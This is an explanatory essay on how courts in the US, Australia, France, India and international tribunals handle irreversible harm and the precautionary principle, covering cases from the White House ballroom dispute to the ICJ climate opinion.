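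Two courts found the ballroom probably illegal, but their order was repeatedly suspended, so it apparently never stopped the work. Associated Press reported that crews were working 20 hours a day and that the Trust's lawyers accused the White House of trying to "outrun the courts". By August 31 the administration said the project was 65% complete, according to NDTV Profit, and the Trust had accused Trump of trying to create a fait accompli, so that a later ruling would make no practical difference.

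The majority in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) concluded that the Trust probably lacked standing, the right to bring the case, and did not decide whether the ballroom was legal. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury particular to them. The Trust relied on one member, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who lives in Washington and expected to visit the neighborhood about once a month. She objected to the size and bulk of the new building. The majority regarded this as distaste, and reasoned that if distaste were enough for standing, almost anyone could challenge almost anything the government did.

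Roberts dissented, along with Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson. Earlier decisions had accepted that courts can protect a person's interest in watching a particular animal, and he saw no reason to treat a historian's interest in looking at the White House differently. The majority answered that plaintiffs in a leading pollution case had also given up fishing and swimming in the river. But Roberts pointed out that people use a historic building mainly by looking at it. His argument fits the older cases better, though it does not settle how a court should distinguish Hoagland from a passerby who dislikes the design just as much.

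The majority also compared the harm on each side. The government submitted declarations from senior security officials, who made several claims:

- The ballroom's height and mass would shield the installation below from attack.
- Each day of delay made it harder for the Secret Service to protect the president.
- A longer construction period would give foreign spies more time to gather information.
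- Stopping work could endanger the half-finished structure.

The majority weighed this against only Hoagland's view of the building. The Trust had told the Court that a stay would harm it irreparably, and the Park Service had predicted "permanent adverse impacts" on the historic surroundings in its own assessment, according to NDTV Profit. Roberts noted that the government had earlier told the trial judge it was doing the underground work for security reasons independent of the ballroom. That weakens the claim that the two were inseparable, although the majority could reply that judges are poorly placed to overrule the Army on how to protect a bunker.

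The majority's first reason for finding irreparable harm to the government was that Leon had probably exceeded his authority by giving an order to another branch. That harm depended on the ruling about standing, and it largely disappears if the Trust did have standing. Vladeck's title points to a related difficulty, which is that it is odd to count delay to a building as a harm if the builder had no right to build it. The balance therefore depends heavily on the legal question that the Court left undecided.

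The half-finished ballroom is reversible in principle, since a future Congress could order its removal, but removal becomes less likely as the $400 million building nears completion. The majority counted the dangers of stopping midway as a reason to let the work continue. In *Marsh*, Breyer had treated the growing difficulty of stopping a project as a reason to halt it early. Each view is reasonable for the stage of construction it addresses, but together they reward a builder who moves quickly. The East Wing was demolished before anyone sued, and by the time the Trust had found the right legal claim, stopping had become expensive.

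The government has asked the Supreme Court to make its temporary order permanent (Buehler, 2026, *Trump Asks High Court To Make Ballroom Decision Permanent*). If the justices decline to hear the case, the stay ends automatically and Leon's injunction takes effect. If they agree to hear it, construction can continue until they rule. The administration told the courts that it expected to finish the frame in November 2026, much of the facade by April 2027 and the whole building by August 2028.

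### The golf course trees

In October 2025 the government moved more than 30,000 cubic yards of soil from the East Wing site to East Potomac, a public golf course on the Potomac River. The move was part of a plan to turn an affordable course into a championship one, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *NEPA Deference Under Seven County Has Its Limits* (2026). The DC Preservation League and two golfers sued in February 2026.

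For months Judge Ana Reyes refused to intervene. Government lawyers told her that the redesign was only a concept and would go through full NEPA review, and they agreed to warn the plaintiffs before removing more than ten trees. The government gave that warning at the close of business on October 9, the Friday before a holiday weekend, and began cutting less than 18 hours later. NPR's *A judge halted D.C. golf course renovations* (2026) reports that 430 trees were lost, while CBS News' *Federal judge blocks Trump from closing historic D.C. golf course, for now* reports more than 500.

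Reyes issued a temporary restraining order on October 12 and a preliminary injunction on October 26. She barred the government from cutting or damaging any more trees without her permission, except where they posed an imminent danger to the public. She also required ten business days' written notice before it closed any part of the park or made any "irreversible modification" to it.

A notice requirement is a modest remedy because the government can still propose a change and defend it, and the judge doesn't have to decide in advance which changes would be too harmful. But the length of the notice matters. Plaintiffs need time to reach a judge, and the earlier promise of notice failed because it didn't give them enough. The order also leaves officials to decide, at least at first, whether a change is irreversible, though Reyes reduced the room for argument by naming trees and closures separately.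 A closure can be reversed and still do irreparable harm to the people it keeps out.

The closure soon became the main dispute. Trump had announced that the course would shut on November 15 for about 15 months. The Interior Department then said it would close the whole park, for reasons that included a failing sea wall it had no current plan to repair. On November 14 Reyes found these reasons pretextual and ordered the government to keep the park open through November 28, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration can’t close D.C. Golf Course for now, judge rules*. She did not require the government to run the golf course. It could still make repairs, and could fence off the area around an immediate hazard if it told her within 24 hours. The government has appealed the October injunction, and Reyes has refused to suspend it during the appeal, as Berg (2026) reported in *Trump Admin.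 Still Can't Cut Trees At DC Golf Course*.

The golfers succeeded where the Trust had failed partly because they had a clearer injury. They played on the course, and Reyes accepted their recreational interests as well as their aesthetic and historic ones. They had also sued while most of what they wanted to protect was still there. Her order could not restore the trees the government had already felled, just as Leon's could not restore the East Wing.

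Irreversibility also helped the plaintiffs get into court. As in the Guam munitions case, they needed to show "final agency action", and the government said it had no final plan. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Reyes looked instead at what the government had already done. It had dumped the soil, ended the operator's lease, cut the trees and announced the closure, and these steps had concrete, irreversible consequences even if the architectural drawings were unfinished. This reasoning makes it harder for an agency to avoid review by describing each step as preliminary.

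### A road in a riverbed

A month before the golf injunction, a federal judge in Seattle stopped a much smaller project on weaker evidence of harm. Floods in December 2025 had shifted the Stehekin River, in Washington's North Cascades, and damaged a road to several properties. The Park Service first planned to rebuild outside the channel, but a landowner refused it temporary access. The Park Service then allowed the county to build 300 to 350 feet of road in the riverbed under a categorical exclusion, a shortened review for types of work that normally have no significant environmental effects.

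State wildlife officials visited the site and found kokanee salmon spawning where the road would go. Ten days later, the Park Service issued a revised exclusion. On September 28, 2026, the judge issued a temporary restraining order, finding it very likely that the original analysis had ignored aquatic life and that the revision had not corrected the mistake. The National Law Review reports that the judge called the evidence of irreparable harm "not particularly strong" but granted the order under the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale because the legal case was strong enough to offset the weaker evidence of harm.

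That comes close to the approach the Supreme Court rejected in *Winter*, which let a strong legal case make up for harm that was merely possible. The order is consistent with *Winter* if the judge thought the harm to the salmon was likely but small. A short order also causes few problems if the road can wait, although this delay was a hardship for people who could not drive to their homes.

The golf and Stehekin orders were both based on likely violations of NEPA. Both came before the December 2026 act, which bars courts from enjoining an authorization on that ground. Judges may disagree about whether a categorical exclusion is an authorization. If it is, future challengers will have to rely on a different law to get the same kind of order. The golfers have already made other claims, including that the government skipped the reviews required for historic places.

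## How much evidence of serious or irreversible damage is enough?

US courts will not usually halt a project unless its opponents show that irreparable harm is likely. Governments adopted the precautionary principle for cases in which the science is too unsettled to show this. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration requires only a "threat" of serious or irreversible damage. But anyone can allege a threat, so courts have had to decide how good the evidence must be, who must supply it and how much protection it justifies. A court gave one of the fullest answers in a dispute over mobile phone reception in Sydney.

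### Two antennas on a club roof

Telstra, an Australian telephone company, wanted to fix two antennas to the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a suburb with poor coverage. The club agreed and council officers recommended approval, but residents feared that the radio waves would make them ill, and the council refused. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales. Bateman and Cashmere (2006), in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*, explain that the appeal was a merits review, in which the judge takes the council's place and decides the application afresh. The court's chief judge, Brian Preston, therefore had to decide whether to allow the antennas, whereas a US judge in a NEPA case decides whether an agency studied a project properly.

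The planning statute did not list precaution among the matters he had to consider, but it listed "the public interest". He held that this included the principles of ecologically sustainable development, one of which is the precautionary principle. Another state law defines that principle in words close to Rio's. It adds that decisions should be guided by careful evaluation to avoid serious or irreversible damage "wherever practicable", and by "an assessment of the risk-weighted consequences of various options".

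### From threat to response

Under *Telstra v. Hornsby Shire Council* (2006), the precautionary principle applies only when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, and the decision-maker may take precautionary measures in proportion to the threat. Preston (2017) explained and defended these steps in *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle*, a talk to Queensland officials.

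Courts disagree about how probable a threat must be. A South Australian court equated "threat" with likelihood, whereas the Supreme Court of Victoria later accepted any risk that was not "far-fetched or fanciful", even an extremely unlikely one. Indirect and cumulative threats count too, so a developer cannot dismiss the harm from a small land clearing if it is one of many.

To judge whether the damage would be serious or irreversible, Preston listed eight factors. Applied to the antennas, they come out roughly as follows.

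| Factor | The antennas at Cheltenham |
|---|---|
| Spatial scale | Local |
| Magnitude of the possible impacts on people and nature | Large if the waves caused disease, but the experts expected no effect |
| Perceived value of the threatened environment | High, since people live there |
| Timing and persistence of the impacts | Exposure would end with the transmissions, but an illness might not |
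| Complexity and connectedness of the impacts | Low, because engineers can measure the waves |
| Manageability, including whether acceptable means exist | Good, because the company can reduce or stop transmission |
| Public concern, and the evidence and reasoning behind it | Strong concern, but no scientific support |
| Reversibility, including the time, difficulty and expense of reversal | Easy and cheap for the antennas, perhaps impossible for an illness |

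The last factor treats reversibility as a matter of degree, much as Sunstein suggested, but an official still has to decide which thing's reversibility to assess. Telstra could have removed the antennas in a day, but the cancer that residents feared might have persisted after the antennas were gone.

Preston interpreted the uncertainty condition as requiring considerable scientific uncertainty. If the condition only required a lack of "full scientific certainty", every case would meet it, because science never provides full certainty. If scientists already know that damage will follow, and how probable it is, the government should still prevent it, but as an ordinary known risk.

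Preston also connected the two conditions, so that the worse the possible damage, the less certain it has to be. However, the uncertainty must be scientific. He took his test, "reasonable scientific plausibility", from the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer. Speculation and intuition do not meet this test, but a purely theoretical risk can, even if most scientists doubt it, as long as some find it credible and someone has worked out the hypothesis rigorously.

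Once both conditions hold, the decision-maker must assume that the damage will occur unless the developer shows that the threat is negligible or does not exist. The burden shifts because, by the time anyone has proved the harm, it may be too late or too expensive to change course. Pain and Holcombe, in *Judgments on Environmental Law in Australia*, call the burden "evidential". It determines who must produce evidence about environmental damage, not who wins the case. A developer who fails to disprove the threat can still get permission, because the assumed damage is only one consideration and the decision-maker may give more weight to jobs or housing.

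The response should become stricter as the threat becomes more serious and more uncertain, though Preston rejected zero risk as a goal and allowed officials to consider cost. His example in the talk was firefighting foam. All such foams can harm rivers, but those containing certain fluorine compounds persist in the environment, which makes their damage harder to undo. Queensland's policy therefore recommended replacing the most persistent foams, but let fire services keep using foams that break down if they took reasonable steps to contain them.

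### Why the residents lost

The residents' claim failed at the first condition. A court-appointed expert, Dr Black, and Telstra's engineers testified that emissions from the antennas would be well below the limit in the Australian safety standard. For comparison, the engineers gave figures for everyday sources. FM radio was the largest at 0.005%, followed by AM radio at 0.00135% and television at 0.0003%, apparently as shares of the permitted exposure. Bateman and Cashmere quote the experts' conclusion that the antennas "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The council relied mainly on the objections of residents, who had no scientific evidence.

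The precautionary principle did not apply because there was no threat of serious or irreversible damage, so the burden of proof did not shift to Telstra. The court approved the antennas subject to conditions, according to an abstract from the UN Environment Programme.

Public concern was one of the eight factors, but it counted only to the extent that evidence supported it. *Fighting Mobile Phone Towers* (2010), a blog post hostile to the protesters, reproduces passages of the judgment in which Preston reasoned that the residents' fears were about something engineers could measure, and that a deliberative democracy should dispel baseless fear rather than regulate in response to it. His wording closely follows Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005). The post contrasts Cheltenham with Bardon, where residents fought a similar mast through the media instead of the courts, and Telstra gave up.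 It treats this as a defeat for science, although a company may reasonably decide that one mast is not worth the bad publicity.

Jacqueline Peel, an Australian legal scholar, argued in 2007 that the plausibility test was too strict. Under the test, she said, the public has to bear the risk of a danger that science has not yet recognized, however little the activity is worth. She thought a community's judgment that precautions were justified could be just as rational as a scientific one. Preston replied that the statute refers to "scientific" certainty, and that the only possible precaution against an implausible threat would be to ban the activity altogether.

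The history of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, offers some support to each of them. Manufacturers sold these gases from the 1930s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that the gases would destroy the ozone layer. Other scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica eleven years later. The theory would have met Preston's test in 1974, long before there was proof. But for the previous forty years there was no plausible theory, so the test would have offered no protection.

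Peel also objected to treating the threat and the uncertainty as separate conditions, because they are closely connected and parts of them cannot be measured. Preston agreed that they are connected but pointed out that the statute begins with "if there are threats". That wording supports treating them as separate conditions, but it does not show that the legislature was right to separate them.

### When precaution leads to a refusal

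Other developers have lost under the same principle. In *Leatch v. National Parks and Wildlife Service* (1993), the New South Wales court refused a license to kill or disturb giant burrowing frogs along the route of a new road, because so little was known about the frogs and another threatened species. In 2010 a tribunal in Victoria refused licenses to pump groundwater because climate change had made future rainfall uncertain and the pumping might have emptied the aquifer permanently. In 2013 Preston refused an extension of the Warkworth coal mine. He found that the company's offer to protect other land as compensation was unlikely to prevent serious and irreversible harm to an endangered ecological community.

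These refusals did not have to be permanent. The *Leatch* court said that further research might justify a license later, and the Warkworth company applied again and won approval in 2015. Because a refused developer can usually return with better evidence, but an emptied aquifer may not refill, there is a strong practical argument for giving the environment the benefit of the doubt, provided that nothing else is lost during the delay.

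But precaution does not always mean refusal. In *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*, Estcourt (2014), a judge of the Supreme Court of Tasmania, quotes a 1997 ruling that it "does dictate caution, but it does not dictate inaction". He complains that coastal policies give planning tribunals little guidance on what a proportionate response would be. He prefers specific instructions, such as Victoria's requirement that planners allow for a sea-level rise of at least 0.8 meters by 2100. A figure like this may turn out to be wrong, but it means tribunals don't have to settle the climate science again in each case.

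Two federal judges read the principle much more narrowly in *Friends of the Gelorup Corridor v. Minister for the Environment and Water* (2023). The minister's department had approved a ring road in Western Australia on about 300 hectares, a third of it native vegetation, and had applied the principle to only one of the protected species affected. According to *A cautious approach to the precautionary principle* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Maddocks, Justices Jackson and Kennett focused on the word "postponing" and reasoned that approving or refusing a road does not postpone a protective measure. Officials therefore had to keep the principle in mind and reason consistently with it, but did not have to work through the conditions for each species.

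The third judge, Justice Feutrill, agreed that the challenge should fail but saw no real difficulty in treating a refusal as a protective measure. His reading seems closer to the purpose of the law, because refusing permission is the most obvious way to protect a forest from a road. The majority's reading also makes it hard to prove that an official ignored the principle. Maddocks notes that the New South Wales court had often applied the principle to development approvals without asking whether the approvals postponed anything.

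### "Or" and "and"

Taken literally, "serious or irreversible" covers trivial permanent harms. Suppose a builder wants to remove a boulder with a patch of common lichen that would take a century to grow back. The loss is irreversible on any planning timescale, so it would satisfy the threat condition, even though it is too minor to justify redesigning a house.

Preston's method avoids this result in practice. He used one list of factors to assess both seriousness and irreversibility, so a judge would weigh the lichen's slow recovery against its small extent and low value. Even if the harm counted as a threat, moving the boulder might be a proportionate response. But this approach gives irreversibility less independent weight. A developer can argue that a permanent loss is too small to count, and someone clearing a forest one hectare at a time could make the same argument for every hectare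 unless the court considered the cumulative effect.

Article 5 of the French Environment Charter covers only damage that is both serious and irreversible, so it excludes the loss of the lichen, which is not serious. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, applied this article in *Stop THT* (2013) to a high-voltage power line between Normandy and the Maine region. Opponents relied on studies that had found more childhood leukemia among families living very close to such lines, though nobody had shown that the lines caused the disease. The court asked whether there was specific evidence of a possible risk, and it accepted the statistical link as plausible enough for the precautionary principle to apply.

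The court also relaxed the requirement that damage be both serious and irreversible. It kept both conditions for damage to the environment itself, but where environmental harm might injure people's health, it required only that the injury be serious. Because the judges read Article 5 alongside the Charter's right to an environment that respects health, they did not have to decide whether a child's leukemia was curable.

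The opponents still lost, because the court did not find the authorities' precautions plainly inadequate. The authorities had arranged to monitor the fields and had offered to buy homes within 100 meters of the line. A year earlier, the same court had ruled against the mayor of Noisy-le-Grand, near Paris, who had blocked a phone mast without specific evidence of a risk. French and Australian judges therefore treated phone masts in almost the same way, despite the difference between "and" and "or". In both countries the result depended mainly on the quality of the evidence.

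### Tanneries in Tamil Nadu

The Supreme Court of India put a heavier burden on developers in *Vellore Citizens' Welfare Forum v. Union of India* (1996). Hundreds of tanneries in Tamil Nadu were discharging untreated waste into rivers and onto land. A survey before the court estimated that the tanneries had made nearly 35,000 hectares of farmland partly or wholly unfit for crops. Local wells were also polluted.

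The court held that the precautionary principle was part of Indian law, although no Indian statute contained it. As the court stated the principle, governments must anticipate and prevent environmental damage, and scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against "serious and irreversible" damage. The court did not explain why it replaced the "or" in Rio's "serious or irreversible" with "and". It also placed the "onus of proof" on the developer or industrialist, who must show that the activity is "environmentally benign".

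Under *Telstra*, a developer has nothing to prove until someone else shows a plausible threat. The *Vellore* rule, as worded, doesn't require anyone to show a threat first. If the Sydney court had applied it, Telstra would have had to prove from the outset that its antennas were harmless. Given the expert evidence, it probably would have succeeded, but a company with a newer, less studied technology might not. The *Vellore* standard, "benign", is also harder to meet than *Telstra*'s "negligible threat", because almost every factory does some harm.

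The tanneries were a poor test of this rule because their damage was visible and could be proved without a presumption. The court fined each tannery 10,000 rupees and ordered those without treatment plants to close. Four years later, in a case about the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada River, a majority of the court limited the *Vellore* rule, holding that the burden ordinarily shifts when the extent of the damage is unknown, as with a polluting factory. The majority considered the effects of a large dam already known, so it asked how to mitigate them. The ruling brought Indian law closer to Preston's distinction between uncertain threats and known ones, but it assumed that engineers could predict the effects on a whole river valley, which the dam's opponents disputed.

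### The objection that precaution forbids everything

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle is incoherent. If a government must avoid every course that might cause serious harm, it can neither act nor refrain from acting, because either may cause such harm. A ban on nuclear power can lead to more coal smoke. Strict testing of a new drug protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die while they wait for it. He thinks the principle seems clear only because people look at some risks and ignore the rest. For instance, they notice the dangers of new technologies more than familiar ones, and they tend to believe that nature is benevolent.

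Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle, which say only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. His objection therefore has little force against Rio's text. It is stronger against *Vellore*, because a developer who had to prove a new technology benign could be stopped even if the old technology was worse. It applies to *Telstra* more than to Rio but less than to *Vellore*. Frank Cross had earlier made a similar criticism of precautions that damage public health, and Preston cites that criticism as a reason for requiring credible evidence before the principle applies.

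The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a reply in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He limits precaution to situations in which it makes sense to use "maximin", a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following John Rawls, he gives three conditions:

- the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
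- the other options have outcomes that are unacceptable.

Gardiner adds that only realistic outcomes count, which excludes the invented catastrophes that critics use to make the principle look absurd. Suppose a city can buy water from a safe but expensive reservoir or from a cheap source that might be poisonous, and nobody can estimate the chance of poisoning. If the savings are trivial, the city should use the reservoir. The principle does not forbid both choices, because the reservoir's worst case is acceptable. On this reading, however, the principle gives no guidance when caution could also lead to disaster, which includes many of the cases Sunstein had in mind.

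In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that any version of the precautionary principle has to specify how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be and what precaution to take. He also requires consistency, which means that a version cannot recommend a precaution that would itself create a harm meeting its thresholds for severity and evidence. If two precautions pass that test, his efficiency requirement favors the less costly one.

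Under Steel's rule, an official who bans a pesticide because it might kill farmworkers has to consider whether equally good evidence suggests that the ban might cause deaths from malaria. If it does, that version of the principle cannot justify the ban. The official could raise one of the thresholds, for example by requiring stronger evidence, until the principle supports only one course. This avoids paralysis but gives whoever sets the thresholds a lot of influence.

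### One bird and one moth

These replies are easiest to compare in a case where both acting and refusing to act could cause an extinction. Biologists in the Galápagos Islands have faced a similar case. The larvae of an introduced fly kill finch chicks in their nests, and researchers have studied a parasitic wasp from the mainland that attacks the fly. If researchers released the wasp and it spread, they could not recall it.

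Suppose that a fly threatens a bird found only on one imaginary island. The bird has an 80% chance of dying out if the agency leaves the fly alone. If the agency releases a wasp to control the fly, that chance falls to 10%, but the wasp has a 5% chance of destroying a native moth that is also found nowhere else. Releasing the wasp would end the option of keeping the island free of it, but the bird will probably die out if the agency refuses.

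Under *Vellore*, the agency would have to show that the release is environmentally benign. It could not, so a court that applied only this requirement would forbid the release, and the bird would probably disappear. The agency could cite the other part of the judgment, which requires governments to prevent environmental damage, but that would leave the court with two conflicting duties.

The *Telstra* steps can also go wrong here. The threat to the moth is plausible and irreversible, and the agency cannot show that a 5% risk is negligible, so the decision-maker must assume that the moth will die out. If the decision-maker makes the same assumption about the bird, the choice is between two certain extinctions, and the difference between a 5% and an 80% risk no longer affects the decision. If the assumption covers only the release, because leaving the fly alone needs no permit, the moth's loss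 counts as certain and the bird's only as a risk, which skews the comparison further.

Peel had criticized this assumption as "overly stark" and wanted decision-makers to assess the risk-weighted consequences of each option instead. Preston replied that triggering the principle would have no effect unless some damage were assumed. His reply is convincing for an ordinary development, where one option risks an irreversible loss and the other risks only profits. For the island, Peel's approach is better. The statute supports it by referring to the risk-weighted consequences of "various options", and Preston does take probability into account when he decides how strict a precaution should be.

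Gardiner's principle does not help the agency decide whether to release the wasp, because the agency has estimates of the probabilities and the worst outcome of either choice is an extinction. Steel's principle is more useful here. A rule against any course with more than a 1% chance of causing an extinction would forbid both options, so it fails his consistency test. A 50% threshold would forbid leaving the fly alone and permit the release. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one species after a release is about 15%, so any threshold between 15% and 80% gives the same answer. If the two chances had been 40% and 45%, the choice of threshold would have decided which species to put at risk, and the agency would have found that choice hard to defend on any other ground.

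The agency could also wait, but waiting risks irreversible harm too. Suppose a year of cage tests would identify a safer strain of wasp and cut the risk to the moth from 5% to 1%, but the delay would raise the risk to the bird from 10% to 12%. If the agency values the species equally, testing reduces the expected loss from 0.15 to 0.13 of a species, so the tests are worthwhile. If the delay would instead raise the bird's risk to 20%, the expected loss would be 0.21, and the agency should release the wasp now.

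The best course may be to make waiting less dangerous. In the Galápagos, conservationists have taken eggs of the critically endangered mangrove finch from wild nests, raised the chicks in captivity, away from the fly, and later released them. If the imaginary agency could protect its bird in the same way, it could more safely spend longer testing the wasp.

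## What have international courts said about irreversible damage?

International judges have less power than Preston, who could refuse a permit and expect officials to enforce the refusal. They can hear a dispute between two states only if both have consented, and they rely on governments to carry out their orders. Their judgments bind only the states in the case. Their advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from bodies such as the UN General Assembly, are not binding by themselves.

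International courts have done much to develop the law on environmental damage, partly because governments agree on broad principles more easily than on firm rules. Mbengue and McGarry (2019), in *General Principles of International Environmental Law*, note that treaties are slow to negotiate and that binding rules can require more scientific certainty than is available. Judges have therefore had to decide what many of the principles mean in practice.

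### A dam treaty on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a joint system of dams on the Danube, with power stations at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and Nagymaros, in Hungary. In February 1989 Hungary agreed to speed up the work. Three months later, fearing for Budapest's drinking water and the floodplain's wildlife, it suspended its work at Nagymaros, which it later abandoned.

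In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary argued that "ecological necessity" justified its decision to stop work on the project. Necessity can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but ruled by 14 votes to one that Hungary had no right to stop work. The court found that the dangers were uncertain, and that uncertainty alone could not establish a peril. A distant danger could count as imminent only if it was already certain to happen. Hungary also had other options. It could have dumped gravel to keep the riverbed from eroding, or purified river water for Budapest, although this would have cost more.

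Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection, whereas in this case it counted against the state that wanted to protect the river. The difference is defensible because Hungary was asking to be excused from a treaty with its neighbor, and treaties would be worth little if governments could escape them by pointing to a possible danger. But the test works poorly for slow, permanent harms, since it may be too late to prevent the damage by the time anyone is certain of it.

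Czechoslovakia responded with a substitute dam at Čunovo, where it controlled both banks. It began construction in November 1991, and in October 1992 it closed the river and diverted 80% to 90% of the water into its own canal. The judges decided by nine votes to six that Czechoslovakia could build the dam, but by ten to five that it could not put it into operation. They reasoned that until Czechoslovakia closed the river, it could still have abandoned the works if the two governments had reached an agreement. The Ninth Circuit later used similar reasoning about the painted trees in Montana.

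The court mentioned irreversibility only when discussing what the two countries should do next. It wrote that "vigilance and prevention are required" because environmental damage is often irreversible and reparation has limits. Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the treaty from Czechoslovakia, therefore had to apply current environmental standards to it, "look afresh" at the effects of the Gabčíkovo plant, and agree on how much water to return to the old riverbed. The court did not set an amount or stop the plant while they negotiated.

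The court also did not order anyone to remove the dam at Čunovo. The plant had been running for nearly five years, and the judges thought demolition would be "out of touch with reality" if the existing structures could serve the treaty's aims. They held that the treaty was still in force and that the two countries should run the Čunovo dam jointly, unless they agreed otherwise. Hungary did not have to build Nagymaros, which no longer had a purpose. Each country owed the other compensation, and the court suggested they cancel their claims.

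The court said that facts created by unlawful conduct do not determine the law, but it based the remedy largely on those facts. Czechoslovakia could have abandoned the dam in 1991, but by 1997 the task was to manage it. Slovakia asked the court for a further judgment in 1998 and withdrew the request only in 2017.

### Pulp mills on the River Uruguay

A state that fears irreversible action before the final judgment can ask the International Court of Justice for provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect the parties' rights until then. The state must show an urgent risk of irreparable harm to those rights, much as a plaintiff must for a preliminary injunction in the United States.

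Argentina asked for such an order in 2006, after Uruguay authorized two pulp mills on its side of the River Uruguay, which forms part of their border. Argentina said Uruguay had done so without the notice and consultation that a 1975 treaty required. It wanted construction to stop because it feared that nobody would move the mills once they were built.

The court refused by 14 votes to one. Argentina had not shown that construction alone threatened the river, and neither mill was due to start operating for another year. The court answered the fear of a fait accompli by saying that Uruguay was building at its own risk, because a final judgment could still require it to modify or dismantle the mills.

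This approach lets a harmless project continue and gives the builder a financial reason to take the lawsuit seriously. But it protects the other side only if judges are willing to order demolition, and Argentina had reason to doubt that after the Danube judgment.

When the International Court of Justice decided *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), one of the two companies involved had moved its mill elsewhere, and the other's mill had been running for more than two years. The court found by 13 votes to one that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina, and by 11 to three that it had not broken its duties to protect the river. It declared that Uruguay had acted unlawfully but declined to order the mill's removal. The treaty did not forbid Uruguay to build once the negotiation period had ended, and the judges thought dismantling the mill would be an inappropriate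 remedy for a procedural breach. The outcome might have been different if Argentina had proved serious pollution.

Argentina also argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay should have to prove that the mill was safe. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the treaty, but not that it reversed the burden of proof. This was less favorable to the environment than *Telstra*, under which a developer must disprove a plausible threat of serious or irreversible damage. Two dissenting judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, objected that the court had weighed conflicting scientific evidence without appointing its own experts. Because the judges had no independent advice, it mattered more that Argentina still had the burden of proof.

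In another case, the court did order work to stop. In 2013 it told Nicaragua to stop dredging in a border wetland that Costa Rica also claimed, and to fill in a trench within two weeks. Five years later it awarded Costa Rica about $379,000 for damage from earlier works, in which Nicaragua had felled nearly 300 trees. Of this, $120,000 was for benefits lost while the wetland recovered. This method suits a wetland that will grow back, but if a species had died out, there would be no recovery date to use in the calculation.

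### Tuna and the deep seabed

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has a wider power to make interim orders. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it can make them to prevent "serious harm to the marine environment" as well as to protect the parties' rights, and the environmental harm need not be irreparable.

The tribunal used this power in *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999). Australia, New Zealand and Japan had shared the fishery under national quotas until they could no longer agree on new ones. Japan then began an "experimental" program that caught extra fish, which it said would show whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand thought the extra catch threatened the tuna. All three agreed that the stock was at its lowest recorded level, but their scientists disagreed about its future.

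The judges admitted that they could not settle the science, but they still ordered each country to keep to its last agreed quota (6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand) and to count any experimental catch toward it. They wrote that the parties should act with "prudence and caution". They applied the central idea of the precautionary principle by acting without waiting for proof, though they did not mention the principle by name. The burden on Japan was also fairly light, since it could continue to fish at the level it had previously accepted. The order lasted less than a year, until an arbitration panel decided in August 2000 that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order.

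The tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber turned this caution into a general duty in a 2011 advisory opinion. Nauru, a Pacific island state, wanted to sponsor a company to explore for minerals on the international seabed, but it could not afford to pay for a major accident. Asked what sponsoring states must do, the chamber answered unanimously that they must exercise "due diligence", which means adopting suitable laws and enforcing them. They do not have to guarantee that the company causes no damage.

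The seabed mining regulations had already made Rio's precautionary approach binding on these states. The chamber went further and held that precaution was part of due diligence in general, finding support in the 1999 tuna order. A state would therefore fail in its duty if it disregarded "plausible indications of potential risks". That phrase does not require the possible damage to be serious or irreversible.

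The tuna order set catch limits in tonnes, but only for three countries and for a short time. The seabed opinion covers every sponsoring state, though each one decides what diligence requires in practice. The chamber also recognized a gap in liability. If the sponsoring state had been diligent and the company could not pay, even permanent damage might go uncompensated.

### The climate opinion of July 2025

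In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change, and what the consequences are if they fail. The court answered on July 23, 2025, and its judges were unanimous on every conclusion.

The court said that, in addition to their duties under the climate treaties, all states have a duty to prevent "significant harm" to the climate system under customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. It rejected some governments' argument that this duty covered only direct damage to a neighbor, such as smoke drifting across a border. It also held that states must consider the combined effect of many activities, even if each one is insignificant by itself.

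The duty concerns how a state behaves, not whether it succeeds. A government must use "all the means at its disposal", and the court called the standard for climate change "stringent". It listed several things that help determine whether a state has been diligent:

- whether it has suitable rules for public bodies and private companies, and enforces them;
- whether it seeks scientific information and acts on it;
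- whether it uses readily available technology;
- whether it follows international standards;
- what it can afford and has the capacity to do;
- whether it takes precautions when the science is uncertain;
- whether it assesses risks and, where necessary, consults other states.

The court quoted Principle 15 on precaution and agreed with the seabed chamber that a state cannot ignore plausible signs of risk. It concluded that precaution "guides States in the determination of the required standard of conduct". Precaution therefore affects how careful a state must be, but the court did not describe it as a separate rule with its own penalties, and it did not revisit the burden of proof. Irreversibility is not a separate test either. A state must do more when the possible harm is more probable and serious, and permanent damage would presumably count as more serious than temporary damage.

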